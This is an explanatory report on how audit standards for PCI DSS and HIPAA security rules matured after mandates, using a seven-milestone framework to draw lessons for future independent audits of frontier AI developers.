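# How long audit standards took to mature after cybersecurity and privacy mandates

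## What an audit standard consists of, and how to date its maturity

An audit standard is a set of written rules that an examiner uses to judge whether an organisation meets its obligations. In cybersecurity and privacy, these obligations concern how the organisation protects data and computer systems. Since the 1990s, governments, payment-card companies and corporate customers have imposed them on hospitals, shops, software firms and many others. Checking compliance takes longer than imposing the obligations, because someone has to turn them into requirements that an outsider can test, work out how to test them, find competent testers and supervise their work.

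Audit standards have matured, or are still maturing, under several regimes. PCI DSS is the set of security rules that card companies impose on businesses that handle card payments. HIPAA is the US law on health information, and GDPR is the European Union's data protection law. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on the safeguards of a company that provides services to other companies. Newer rules cover US defence contractors and some California businesses. The history of these regimes is relevant to audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Illinois requires independent audits of these developers from 2028, and the standards for such audits are at an early stage.

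### The parts of an audit regime

Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, give the international definition of an audit as a "systematic, independent, documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far an organisation fulfils specified requirements. Dependable auditing requires criteria, a method, qualified auditors, regular audits, and oversight of the auditors.

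Audit criteria are the written requirements against which the auditor judges. The IAASB, the board that writes international standards for accountants' assurance work, asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and it rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Reliability is probably the hardest to achieve, because different auditors in similar circumstances should reach reasonably consistent results. They could easily disagree about whether a company met the requirement "Take reasonable care of customer records", but they can test whether it met "Close a departing employee's account within one working day". The second requirement describes a control, meaning a specific safeguard that an auditor can test. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate completeness with a coffee pot. A standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but leaves out the heating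 element cannot show that the pot is safe.

Precise requirements can limit design choices, though. A standard for a water pipe can specify the pressure the pipe must withstand, or it can specify the metal and the diameter. Carnahan and Phelps prefer the pressure standard because it leaves manufacturers free to change the design. But that works only because a laboratory can pressurize a pipe and see whether it bursts. Few security tests are as clear, which is one reason people who write security criteria tend to fall back on lists of prescribed measures.

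The audit method is the written procedure that sets what the auditor tests, how large a sample to draw and what counts as evidence. For the departing-employee control, the auditor might take 25 names from the payroll office's list of leavers and compare each leaving date with the computer system's log. Asking the IT manager whether the team closes accounts on time would be quicker but would provide much weaker evidence. The IAASB generally ranks what an auditor observes directly above what the auditor learns by inquiry, and evidence from outside the organisation above evidence from within it. Without a shared method, two auditors can apply the same criteria and do very different amounts of work. But the IAASB warns that under a highly prescriptive method, experienced staff may stop fitting their procedures to the organisation they are auditing.

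Next, someone must establish who is competent to audit. This is usually done through accreditation, the formal recognition that an auditor or certification body can do a particular kind of assessment. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* reproduces the current international definition, which covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation. An accreditation body assesses the certifier, the certifier assesses the organisation, and at the top accreditation bodies assess one another. Accreditation matters most where the client pays. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared thirteen audit systems, mostly American, from nursing homes to company accounts, and found an accreditation scheme in every case where the audited organisation chooses and pays an outside auditor.

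Audits also have to recur. An auditor's conclusion about a process covers a stated period, and under the IAASB's framework the auditor offers no view on whether the process will keep working afterwards. A pilot or a single campaign of audits may show that the method is workable, but it leaves most organisations unexamined, and its results soon go out of date.

Oversight means that an outside body examines the auditors' finished work and can penalise poor work. The best-known example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and more than a century after modern financial auditing emerged. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit. The PCAOB seems to have helped.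 Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors subject to PCAOB inspection produced better audits than those the PCAOB could not inspect, though the second group typically audited foreign companies and may have differed in other ways. Accreditation can provide some of the same discipline if checks continue after the first approval. For example, the US workplace-safety agency continues to audit the private testing laboratories it recognises.

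Standard-setters can also use inspection findings to decide what to change in a standard. The IAASB wants standards revised in response to feedback, but cautions that each revision requires time and training from auditors.

### Who demands proof, and who checks it

A mandate is a binding demand for security or privacy measures, or for proof of them. It can come from a law, such as HIPAA or GDPR, just as US rules call for independent testing of children's products. It can come from a contract, which is how PCI DSS reaches merchants, just as a confectionery company might secure the right to inspect a supplier's factory. In a looser sense, it can come from customers who will not buy without proof, as with SOC 2. Similarly, no law requires the Energy Star efficiency label on a refrigerator, but a manufacturer that wants to sell to shoppers who look for it has to obtain independent certification.

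Some regulators do the checking with their own staff. US inspectors visit nursing homes on a recurring cycle, read clinical records, interview people and disclose what they find, and the home does not choose or pay them. *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program* describes similar audits for health data, which the civil rights office of the US health department (HHS) carries out under a published protocol.

An accountant's attestation is a signed professional opinion on claims that an organisation makes. A familiar example is the yearly audit of a listed company's accounts. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a short guide from the English chartered accountants' institute, describes three parties: the practitioner, the party responsible for the information, and at least one intended user other than the responsible party. In a company audit, directors prepare the accounts, the accountant examines them and investors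 rely on the result. SOC 2 applies the same arrangement to claims about security controls. The accountant's opinion gives what the profession calls reasonable assurance, which CAQ (2022), an organisation of US audit firms, described as "high but not absolute". It cannot be absolute because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

A certificate is an independent body's attestation that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. For example, a private certifier visits farms that sell under the US organic label and checks them against a federal standard. The farm pays the certifier, which shoppers tolerate because the certifier is accredited. ISO 27001 certificates follow the same model. IAF's *What is certification* (2021), from the former international association of accreditation bodies, quotes the ISO definition, which makes certification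 one kind of "attestation". Accountants use the same word for their own opinions. A company with a SOC 2 report therefore has an attestation in the accountants' sense but, strictly speaking, no certificate, even if its website claims one.

Whether a check is called an audit or a self-assessment may matter less than how it is set up. Raji and colleagues argue that an outside audit can be "functionally indistinguishable" from self-assessment if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces few consequences.

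### Seven dates

The parts of a regime are introduced at different times, so its age depends on which one you count from. Seven milestones cover the process, and the right-hand column of the table dates them for an invented case in which a country passes a law requiring makers of internet-connected door locks to protect records of who came home and when.

| Milestone | What fixes the date | Door-lock law |
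|---|---|---|
| Duty adopted | A legislature passes the law, or a company or standards body announces the rule | 2010 |
| Duty binding | Organisations must comply or face consequences | 2013 |
| Criteria published | The first requirements appear that are specific enough to judge against | 2015 |
| Audit method published | Auditors receive a common written procedure for testing | 2017 |
| Auditors qualified | The first auditors gain accreditation or similar recognition | 2018 |
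| Audits routine | Organisations under the duty undergo audits on a regular cycle | 2020 |
| Auditors inspected | An outside body starts checking the auditors' own work | 2022 |

A regime has a working audit practice once criteria, method, qualified auditors and routine audits all exist. For the door locks, that happens in 2020. The practice is mature once an outside body also inspects the auditors and the standard has been revised from experience. If the first such revision came out in 2021, the practice matured in 2022, when the outside inspections began.

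A minister defending the law could say that the standard took two years, from 2013, when the duty became binding, to 2015, when the criteria were published. A critic could say that it took twelve, from the law's passage in 2010 to mature practice in 2022. Both would have the dates right, but the minister's count leaves out the wait for auditors. A lock maker could read the requirements in 2015 but could not hire a qualified auditor until 2018.

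The starting point depends on the question. The adoption date is fairer for judging the people who write standards, since they can begin work that day. The binding date is better for measuring how long companies had a duty that nobody could routinely check. For the door locks, that was seven years, from 2013 to 2020.

Real regimes don't always fit these milestones neatly. The text of ISO 27001 existed before anyone required it, so the time from duty to criteria is negative. The customer demand behind SOC 2 built up gradually, so it has no adoption date. Whether audits are "routine" is a matter of degree, and two careful people could date that milestone a year or two apart. Some regimes have not reached the later milestones. Comparisons need to include them, with the years elapsed so far as a minimum, because averaging only the finished regimes would make the process look faster than it is.

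### What a mature practice does not guarantee

None of these dates measures security. The US retailer Target obtained PCI DSS certification in September 2013, according to its chief financial officer, John Mulligan. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) uses press and expert accounts to reconstruct the breach that followed. Attackers entered Target's network on 12 November with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor and planted software on the tills to copy card data. Target's security team did not act on alarms from its own detection system. The thieves took details of about 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

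Several explanations fit these facts. The assessor may have missed a weakness, Target may have let its controls slip in the weeks after the assessment, or the criteria may not have covered the attackers' point of entry. PCI DSS required two-factor authentication for remote access to payment networks, but the committee's staff observed that the billing system to which the contractor probably had access was not technically related to the tills. Mulligan gave no details of the audit, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. Digital Transactions, a payments trade magazine, reported at the time that Target had joined a growing list of companies that passed their annual PCI inspection and disclosed a breach less than a year later. Judging whether the inspections reduce breaches would also require the breach rate among similar companies that failed or skipped them.

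Accountants call the resulting disappointment the expectations gap. The public takes a clean audit as proof that there is no fraud, while the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. A mature regime can also deteriorate. The US aviation regulator had decades of certification experience when two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Brundage and colleagues report that the regulator had by then delegated so much of the work that Boeing self-certified 96% of the aircraft's parts.

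### Three questions for each regime

The first question about each regime is how long it took to get from a duty to a working practice, and from there to a mature one. The second is whether the mandate helped. A mandate can bring money and people into auditing, but it can also go unenforced for years or produce a checklist before anyone knows which controls are worth checking. The only way to tell whether mandates helped is to compare the regimes that began with a law with those that did not.

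Most of the seven milestones have yet to happen for AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI systems, found that over half of the documents name no explicit auditor role and that fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. AI also changes faster than what auditors usually examine, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They expect the field to have far less time than finance had. Whether it can move faster depends a good deal on how much of the delay in older regimes went into writing and testing standards and how much was simply waiting.

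## PCI DSS: card companies impose a standard by contract

Card companies set the security rules for payment cards without legislation. A merchant that wants to take Visa cards needs an account with a bank, called an acquirer, that collects its card payments, and the acquirer has to follow Visa's rules. Visa could therefore write a security duty into those rules, fine acquirers whose merchants ignored it, and leave the acquirers to put pressure on the merchants. Few large retailers could afford to stop taking cards, so the pressure was strong. Even so, Visa took about six years to get most of the largest US merchants through an audit.

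### From several programmes to one standard

The card companies announced security programmes in 1999, as online shopping brought new fraud. According to van Oosten, in *The History of PCI Security*, Visa introduced its Cardholder Information Security Program the following year, and MasterCard, Discover and JCB had their own programmes. Visa made its programme mandatory from June 2001 (*Credit Card Data Security*, Fuel Oil News, 2008).

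Visa had an audit method before the card industry had a common standard. Its *Security Audit Procedures and Reporting*, in circulation by mid-2003, was a guide for independent security firms checking merchants and service providers against Visa's requirements. In 2004 Visa also had a *Self-Assessment Questionnaire for Level 3 Merchants*, for smaller online sellers.

Version 1.0 of PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, followed in December 2004. Accounts of who wrote it differ slightly. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)?* (2012) describes it as an alignment of Visa's programmes with MasterCard's. Van Oosten says Visa developed the first version and released it under its own brand, and the other companies cooperated on later updates. In both accounts Visa's existing requirements were the core, so the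 three and a half years between the binding duty and the common standard probably went more into getting competitors to agree on requirements than into inventing them.

Many merchants didn't notice Visa's programme. Just over four years after it began, the American Booksellers Association's *Visa Security Program Is Required of All Retailers* warned that the programme's existence might surprise many booksellers.

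In 2006 Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which took over the standard and issued version 1.1. The Council revises the standard and approves the firms that assess compliance with it. The card companies kept responsibility for enforcement and still have it. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data* states that the Council owns the standard and Visa manages compliance.

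### Who has to prove what

Every business that stores, processes or transmits card data has to comply, but how it proves compliance depends on its size. Each card company sets its own levels, and Visa's are typical. The counts and shares below come from Visa's *U.S. PCI DSS Compliance Status* (2015).

| Level | Visa transactions a year | US merchants, June 2015 | Share of Visa transactions | Usual proof |
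|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | 476 | 50% | On-site audit and quarterly scans |
| 2 | 1 to 6 million | 1,088 | 13% | Scans, a questionnaire and in some cases an on-site audit |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million, online | 3,586 | Under 5% | Questionnaire and quarterly scans |
| 4 | All smaller merchants | About 5 million | 32% | Questionnaire and quarterly scans |

A Qualified Security Assessor from a firm that the Council has approved does the on-site audit. The assessor inspects network and database settings, looks at software updates and interviews staff. An Approved Scanning Vendor tests the merchant's systems over the internet. The self-assessment questionnaire is the merchant's own account of its controls.

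The questionnaire matters most for small merchants, and an outsider can verify very little of it. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) sorted the 340 questions in the longest merchant version. No scanner can check 271 of them, which concern company policies or what the merchant's applications can do. A scanner could verify 31 of the other 69. The paper found no direct legal penalty for an untruthful answer, although a card company may fine a merchant if a breach later exposes the failure.

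Even the largest merchants could answer some questions without having their answers checked. In July 2007 Visa announced that 96% of Level 1 and Level 2 merchants were not keeping prohibited data, such as the full contents of the magnetic stripe, which a thief can use to make a counterfeit card. Schuman (2007), in *Retailers Not Exactly Where Visa Wants Them to Be*, noted that this figure seemed to be based on the retailers' own statements. Mark Rasch, a former head of the US Justice Department's high-tech crimes unit, told him it was like being asked whether your doors are locked and saying yes until you find one that isn't.

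Visa had some reason to start with the big companies. One of its vice presidents, Eduardo Perez, told Schuman that Level 4 merchants accounted for about 80% of data breaches but fewer than 5% of compromised cards.

### Fines, incentives and a deadline

Visa relied on fines until the end of 2006. insideARM, a debt-collection industry publication, carried Visa's December 2006 announcement of a broader programme aimed at the acquirers of the 1,200 largest US merchants. Visa offered $20 million in incentives, with a one-time payment to an acquirer for each merchant that validated by 31 March 2007 and a smaller one for validation by the end of August. Acquirers would pay between $5,000 and $25,000 a month for each merchant that missed its deadline, which was 30 September 2007 for Level 1 and 31 December for Level 2. From October 2007, only transactions from compliant merchants would qualify for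 Visa's lower fee tiers.

The fee tiers may have mattered more than the fines. The maximum fine comes to $300,000 a year, and a merchant with six million transactions a year would lose as much if its fees rose by five cents a transaction.

The share of Level 1 merchants with a validated assessment moved as follows.

| Date | Level 1 merchants validated | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | About 12% | |
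| May 2006 | 18% | |
| December 2006 | 36% | Visa announces the programme |
| May 2007 | 35% | First incentive date has passed |
| July 2007 | 40% | |
| September 2007 | 65% | Level 1 deadline |
| December 2007 | 77% | Visa is levying monthly fines |
| August 2008 | 81% | |
| June 2015 | 95% | |

insideARM (2008) carried a release in which Visa credited its mix of incentives, education and fines for the rise from 12% to 77%. The timing supports this only in part. The share had already tripled in the nine months before the announcement, perhaps because acquirers faced fines if they had not filed a compliance plan for each Level 1 merchant by the end of September 2006. It then stood still for five months and jumped around the deadline. That doesn't mean the incentives failed, since half of the Level 1 merchants were still correcting faults in July 2007, and repairs to a large retailer's tills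 take time. There was also a scare. In January 2007 the retailer TJX disclosed a breach that exposed more than 90 million cards, and this must have concentrated minds whatever Visa was paying.

The 77% also depends on which merchants are counted. It covers 326 merchants, but Schuman (2008), in *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing*, found that Visa had left out another 38 whose deadline it had moved to September 2008. If none of those had validated, the share was about 69%. The same adjustment for Level 2 cuts the published 62% to about 44%. Schuman saw the omission as a way to make the numbers look stronger. Digital Transactions' *Visa Reports Mid-Sized Merchants Are Making PCI Progress* gives a more innocent reason, that merchants whose growth had moved them up a level during 2007 had an extra year. Both explanations may be right, and compliance rose steeply with or without the omitted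 merchants.

Later progress was slower. Digital Transactions' *More Big Merchants Comply, But PCI Likely Still Foreign to Small Fry* gives the 81% figure for August 2008. The share levelled off at about 95%. American Banker's *No Dramatic Change In Merchant PCI Compliance* puts it at 96% at the end of one December, without giving the year, and Visa's own table gives 95% for mid-2015. Visa moved later outside the United States. Business Travel News reported a deadline of 30 September 2010 for the largest merchants in Visa's other regions except Europe, and Visa put the compliant share of the largest retailers worldwide at just over 76%.

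Measured by the seven milestones, the largest US merchants had a working audit practice by about the end of 2007, six and a half years after the duty became binding and three years after the common standard. A date for small merchants is hard to name. In September 2009, Visa still published no compliance percentage for Level 4, which made up 99% of its US merchants, according to ATM Marketplace's *Visa says PCI compliance with large merchants is high, smaller merchants lag* (2009). In its 2015 table, Visa described their compliance as "moderate".

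### Passing in September, failing in May

The telecoms company Verizon also sells PCI assessments, and since 2010 it has published compliance figures very different from Visa's. In 2012 only 11.1% of the organisations it studied were fully compliant. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* gives the figures since 2015.

| Year | Fully compliant | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
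| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The two series measure compliance at different times. Visa counts a merchant as compliant once it has passed its annual assessment, which it may do after weeks of repairs. Verizon looks at interim assessments, some months before the annual one, and counts only organisations that have every applicable control in place. Nearly all the organisations assessed had passed before. Suppose a retailer passes in September, lets its inventory of systems go out of date over the winter, fails an interim assessment in May, repairs the fault and passes again in September. Visa would count it as compliant throughout, but Verizon would count it as non-compliant.

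Full compliance is also a strict test. Verizon's *Methodology* counts 252 control requirements and 440 test procedures in version 3.2.1. If an organisation had an independent 99% chance of meeting each requirement, it would meet all 252 about 8% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true odds are better than that, but the calculation shows why an organisation can miss only a few controls and still fail. The average gap was smaller in 2023 than in 2016, but the share of organisations with no gap had fallen by three quarters.

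The samples also differ, as Visa counts large US merchants while Verizon collects reports from its own assessors and from other firms that choose to contribute. Verizon had 155 reports for 2019 and 173 for 2020, and does not claim that they are representative. Organisations that pay for an interim assessment may be unusually careful or unusually worried, so it is hard to say which way this biases the result.

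The reported compliance rate depends heavily on the mix of regions in the sample. Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) reports that compliance rose by 15.5 percentage points in 2020, and attributes the rise to more data from the Asia-Pacific region, where 85% of organisations passed. The region's share of the sample grew from 9.3% to 23.0%. Had its share stayed the same, the 2020 rate would have been about 36% instead of 43.4%, so roughly half of the rise came from the change in the sample.

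Verizon's 2023 percentages for the twelve main requirements all correspond to whole numbers out of 63, so the sample was probably about that size, and the most recent figure, 14.3%, would be nine organisations. Verizon suggests that preparing for a new version of the standard took up time and attention that year. The year-to-year changes are therefore weak evidence. The overall level is better evidence, because in every year since 2015 at most 56% of these organisations had everything in place between annual assessments, although nearly all had passed before.

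According to Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights*, organisations were expected in 2004 to reach effective and sustainable compliance with PCI DSS within about five years. Fifteen years later, fewer than half were keeping their controls in place.

### An experiment on the scanners

Most merchants never meet an assessor, so the quality of the remote scans matters a good deal. To test it, Rahaman and colleagues set up OpenCart, a common open-source shopping system, on a rented server with a dummy payment connection and planted 35 violations of the standard. Six concerned stored data, such as card numbers kept in plain text, which a remote scanner cannot see. The other 29 were visible from outside, and the rules require a merchant to fix 26 of those before it can pass.

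The researchers then hired six scanners as an ordinary customer would, at prices from about $240 to $2,995 a year. Four were on the Council's approved list, and two sold PCI scans without approval. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the scanner required and ordered another, until the site passed.

All six certified a shop that still had serious flaws. The strictest service found 21 of the 29 visible violations and passed the site with seven remaining. The most lenient, one of the two unapproved services, found seven and passed it with 25 remaining. The most expensive service used the same scanning system as one that cost $495 and gave the same results. None detected that the shop sent sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. None found the two planted openings for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a login form.

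Some of these misses are understandable because flaws in a web application are hard to find from outside. When the researchers ran four general-purpose web scanners on the flaws that the PCI scanners had missed, those also found almost nothing. But all six PCI scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the whole internet, and only two treated this as a reason to fail the site, although the Council's scanning guide calls for automatic failure in that case. By the researchers' count, five of the six broke the guide by passing over faults they had already found. The researchers suggest a commercial motive, since a vendor that fails many customers may lose them to one that doesn't.

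The researchers then examined 1,203 real websites that took card payments: 810 from ten categories of popular site and 393 from the top and bottom of a ranking of the million most visited. To avoid disrupting live sites, they wrote a lightweight scanner that checked for 17 of the 29 visible violations. It found at least one violation on 94% of the sites and at least one disqualifying violation on 86%. Sixty-eight sites passed every check. Disqualifying violations appeared on 82% of the most popular sites and 95% of those at the bottom of the ranking.

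The most common fault behind the 86% figure, probably the study's best-known number, was loading scripts from other companies without checking that nobody had altered them. This affected 63% of sites, and the researchers rated it as medium severity. More dangerous faults were rarer: 14% of sites failed to redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, 9% ran a vulnerable version of remote-access software, and 5% left a database port open. The researchers did not see the sites' certificates and had to assume that the sites had passed a scan, because acquirers demand one. Faults could have persisted because a site's scanner missed them or because its bank never read the report. The researchers did not test on-site audits, so the results are not direct evidence about the assessors who visit large merchants.

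The researchers sent the paper to the Council in May 2019. The Council passed it to the companies that run the test sites applicants must scan successfully to become approved scanning vendors. The Council said it updates these sites to stop vendors from gaming them and routinely warns or removes vendors after customer complaints. It also said that card companies and acquirers need automatic ways to inspect compliance reports, which fits the suspicion that many go unread.

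### Training and policing the assessors

Assessors learned much of their trade on the job. The PCI Security Standards Council collected some of their memories in a 2026 podcast for its twentieth anniversary. One assessor had attended the first assessor class, at Visa's offices in Foster City, California. Another, Gary Glover of the assessment firm SecurityMetrics, recalled that early assessors had little training in writing reports, and that their reports "probably didn't have quite enough detail". He thought the Council's training had since improved both the testing and the reports. Guests on an anniversary podcast are likely to be kind, but Glover's admission about the early reports is more believable because it goes against his interest.

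The Council's main sanction is removing a firm from its list, because unlisted firms cannot sell official assessments or scans. Oversight therefore rests with an industry body whose founders also enforce the standard. But the Council does not see how the whole system performs. When Verizon reported falling compliance in 2018, the PCI Security Standards Council (2018) replied that it has no part in enforcement and no visibility into the survey results.

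In March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, ordered nine assessment companies, including PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant and Verizon, to explain how they work (FTC, 2016). It asked for sample assessments and for details of other services the companies sold, including forensic audits. Data Protection Report (2016) adds that the orders covered how the companies bid for and staffed the work, and the number and percentage of clients they found compliant. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the companies had 45 days to reply and had to state their revenue from assessments.

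The FTC asked what you would ask if you suspected that assessors were selling passes. An assessor that almost never fails a client may have well-prepared clients or low standards, and one that also sells the client other security services has a reason to be lenient. The FTC issued the orders under its power to gather information for studies, so it was not accusing anyone. Still, the orders came about ten years after the Council took charge of approving assessors, and the agency evidently did not have these basic numbers.

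### Breaches at companies that had passed

When a company is breached soon after passing its assessment, as Target was, the industry usually replies that no truly compliant company has ever been breached. Verizon's 2019 report supports a version of this claim. Its investigators had never examined a breached company that was truly compliant at the time, even if the company held a signed attestation. None of the breached organisations they investigated from 2016 to 2018 met all twelve main requirements.

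This is some evidence that compliance protects companies. Between 37% and 55% of the organisations in Verizon's interim assessments were fully compliant in those years. If attackers succeeded equally often against compliant and non-compliant companies, a good share of the breached companies should have been compliant too, but none were. However, the two groups may differ in other ways. Investigators who arrive after a break-in also know where to look, and they have far more reason to find a missing control than an assessor whom the company has hired for its annual check. In 28.7% of the cases, Verizon could not say which requirement's failure had caused the breach.

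If every breached company with a signed attestation was non-compliant, then either the assessor was wrong or the controls lapsed soon afterwards, and a bank relying on the attestation could not have known. Visa's 2010 *List of Compliant Service Providers* includes a disclaimer that being listed means only that a provider validated its compliance through an independent assessor's report, and that Visa does not endorse the provider.

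Visa's count of reported incidents rose from about 220 in 2006 to 348 in the first eight months of 2007, according to Schuman's 2008 article, which drew on slides from a Visa executive. The increase is a poor test of whether the audits helped, because validation among the largest merchants had barely risen by July 2007. It is also unclear whether more breaches occurred or companies became more willing to report them.

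### Version 4 and its dates

The standard went through many revisions. Version 3.0 came out in November 2013, 3.1 in April 2015 and 3.2 in April 2016. At that point, according to Verizon's 2024 report, the Council declared that the standard was mature. A minor revision, 3.2.1, followed in May 2018 and lasted until March 2024, longer than any other version.

The Council published version 4.0 in March 2022. CRN India's *Verizon Business 2023 Payment Security Report* (2023) counts 64 new requirements and calls the update the largest change since 2004. The document grew from 139 pages to 360, mostly through added guidance. Several changes address problems seen in practice. Companies now have to give more explicit evidence that controls keep working between assessments, the weakness shown in Verizon's series. They also have to list and authorise the scripts that run on their payment pages, a requirement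 that addresses a problem close to the most common fault in the Rahaman study.

Version 4.0 also introduced a "customized" approach, under which a company can meet the purpose of a requirement with a control of its own design. Like the pressure standard for water pipes, this gives companies more freedom, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgement. Verizon already considered it largely a matter of opinion whether a requirement is in place.

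The Council let companies use either version for two years, until 3.2.1 expired on 31 March 2024, and gave them until 31 March 2025 to meet certain requirements. Version 4.0.1 became the only active version after 31 December 2024 and was still current in 2026. Assessors found some companies still working on the transition after the March 2024 deadline. Verizon thought it was too early in 2024 to tell whether the new version would lead companies to keep their controls in place for longer.

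## HIPAA: a security law that waited years for audits

Visa had an audit procedure in circulation about two years after its security programme became mandatory. The same step took more than seven years in American health care, even though federal law imposed the security requirements.

Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) on 21 August 1996. The act allowed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to set privacy and security standards for health information. HHS proposed a Security Rule for electronic records in August 1998 and issued the final text in February 2003. Most organisations had to comply by 20 April 2005, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*. The rule applied to "covered entities", which are health plans, providers that bill electronically,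 and the clearinghouses that process billing data between plans and providers. Since September 2013 it has also applied to their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient records for them.

Covered entities had to evaluate their own compliance, but no outsider had to check it. HHS mostly investigated complaints and occasionally opened its own reviews, often after a press report, according to *And the New HIPAA Cop Is …*, a 2011 note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act. Section 13411 required HHS to "provide for periodic audits" of compliance but set no number or frequency.

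HIPAA therefore has two starting points, and the delay looks very different depending on which one you use.

| Step | Date | Years since HIPAA | Years since HITECH |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA passed | August 1996 | 0 | |
| Security Rule proposed | August 1998 | 2.0 | |
| Security Rule final | February 2003 | 6.5 | |
| Security Rule binding | April 2005 | 8.7 | |
| HITECH requires audits | February 2009 | 12.5 | 0 |
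| Audit contract signed | June 2011 | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| First test audits begin | November 2011 | 15.2 | 2.7 |
| Audit protocol published | June 2012 | 15.8 | 3.4 |
| Pilot ends | December 2012 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Second phase announced | March 2016 | 19.6 | 7.1 |

### Why the Security Rule is hard to audit

The rule requires "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards, and what is reasonable depends on an organisation's size, its technical capabilities, the cost of the measure and the likelihood of harm. HHS had to write one rule for both hospital chains and dentists with three employees, and it wanted the text to still apply as technology changed.

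Some of the rule's detailed measures are "required" and others are "addressable". An organisation must adopt an addressable measure if it is reasonable and appropriate for that organisation. Otherwise, it must document why not and adopt an equivalent alternative if that would be reasonable. Encryption of stored records is addressable, so a clinic with unencrypted laptops may comply, but only if it has a sound written explanation. That explanation can go out of date. Davis Wright Tremaine gave the example of a 2005 analysis that rejected laptop encryption as too expensive, which would need revisiting because costs had changed.

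Auditors might disagree about whether such an explanation is good enough. The civil rights office of HHS, which enforces the rule, avoided some of this disagreement by testing more specific things. Sanches, the official who led the audits, explained in the presentation *2012 HIPAA Privacy and Security Audits* that the rules "were made auditable and measureable by developing performance criteria". According to a law firm article on the legal publishing site Mondaq, there were 77 such criteria for the Security Rule and 88 for the privacy and breach notification rules. Where an organisation had not fully adopted an addressable measure, the auditor looked for a document recording what it had left out and why.

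Most auditors would agree on whether such a document exists. But its existence doesn't show that the decision was sensible, so a hospital with good paperwork and weak security could do well in an audit. The criteria became more consistent partly because they tested paperwork, which is easier to assess than the security the rule was meant to ensure.

### The pilot of 2011 and 2012

HHS began in March 2010 by hiring the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to study audit methods. The firm finished the study that August. In June 2011, HHS paid Booz Allen another $180,000 to identify organisations that could be audited. The day after awarding that contract, it gave the accounting firm KPMG $9.2 million to write an audit protocol and use it on as many as 150 organisations by the end of 2012.

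KPMG and the civil rights office finished a draft protocol in November 2011. They tried it on 20 organisations, completed the fieldwork on 1 March 2012 and finalised the design in April. HHS posted the protocol on its website on 26 June, and KPMG finished the remaining audits by December.

Writing and testing the audit method took about ten months. The Security Rule had by then been binding for seven years, so the difficulty of drafting explains very little of the delay. Most of the delay came before Congress required audits, and planning and contracts took more than two years after that.

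*HIPAA Privacy, Security and Breach Notification Audits* (Rinker, 2013), a presentation by another HHS official, describes the audit procedure. An organisation received a letter and a request for documents. Auditors then spent three to five business days on site and wrote a draft report, and the organisation had ten business days to respond. To test whether a provider obtained patients' permission when required, an auditor asked the privacy officer whether there was a process for deciding when permission was needed, then checked that each case in a sample had a valid authorisation.

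David Harlow, a health lawyer who writes HealthBlawg, reported in November 2011 that each audit was supposed to take about 30 business days. The stages in Rinker's timeline add up to between 74 and 186. Some problems were basic. KPMG had old addresses for some organisations, and others turned out not to be covered by HIPAA. Some produced policies so new that they had not trained anyone on them. Rinker also lists "intentional misrepresentation" to the auditors, and organisations that disowned statements their own staff had made.

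HHS had cut the planned number of audits to 115 by the time it published the protocol. The contract allowed for this because nobody knew how much work each audit would need. If KPMG received the full $9.2 million, each audit cost about $80,000, including a share of the cost of writing the protocol.

The results were poor, especially among providers.

| | Providers | Health plans | Clearinghouses | All |
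|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations in the pilot | 61 | 47 | 7 | 115 |
| No findings or observations | 2 | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| Tested on security | 59 | 35 | 7 | 101 |
| No complete and accurate risk assessment | 47 (80%) | 20 (57%) | 2 (29%) | 69 (68%) |

An organisation decides what counts as reasonable and appropriate using a risk assessment, which identifies where its patient data is and what could go wrong with it. Two thirds of the organisations did not have a complete one, so any explanations they had for skipping addressable measures were probably poorly supported. Of the 59 providers tested on security, 58 had at least one security finding or observation. Security made up 28% of the possible findings and 60% of the actual ones.

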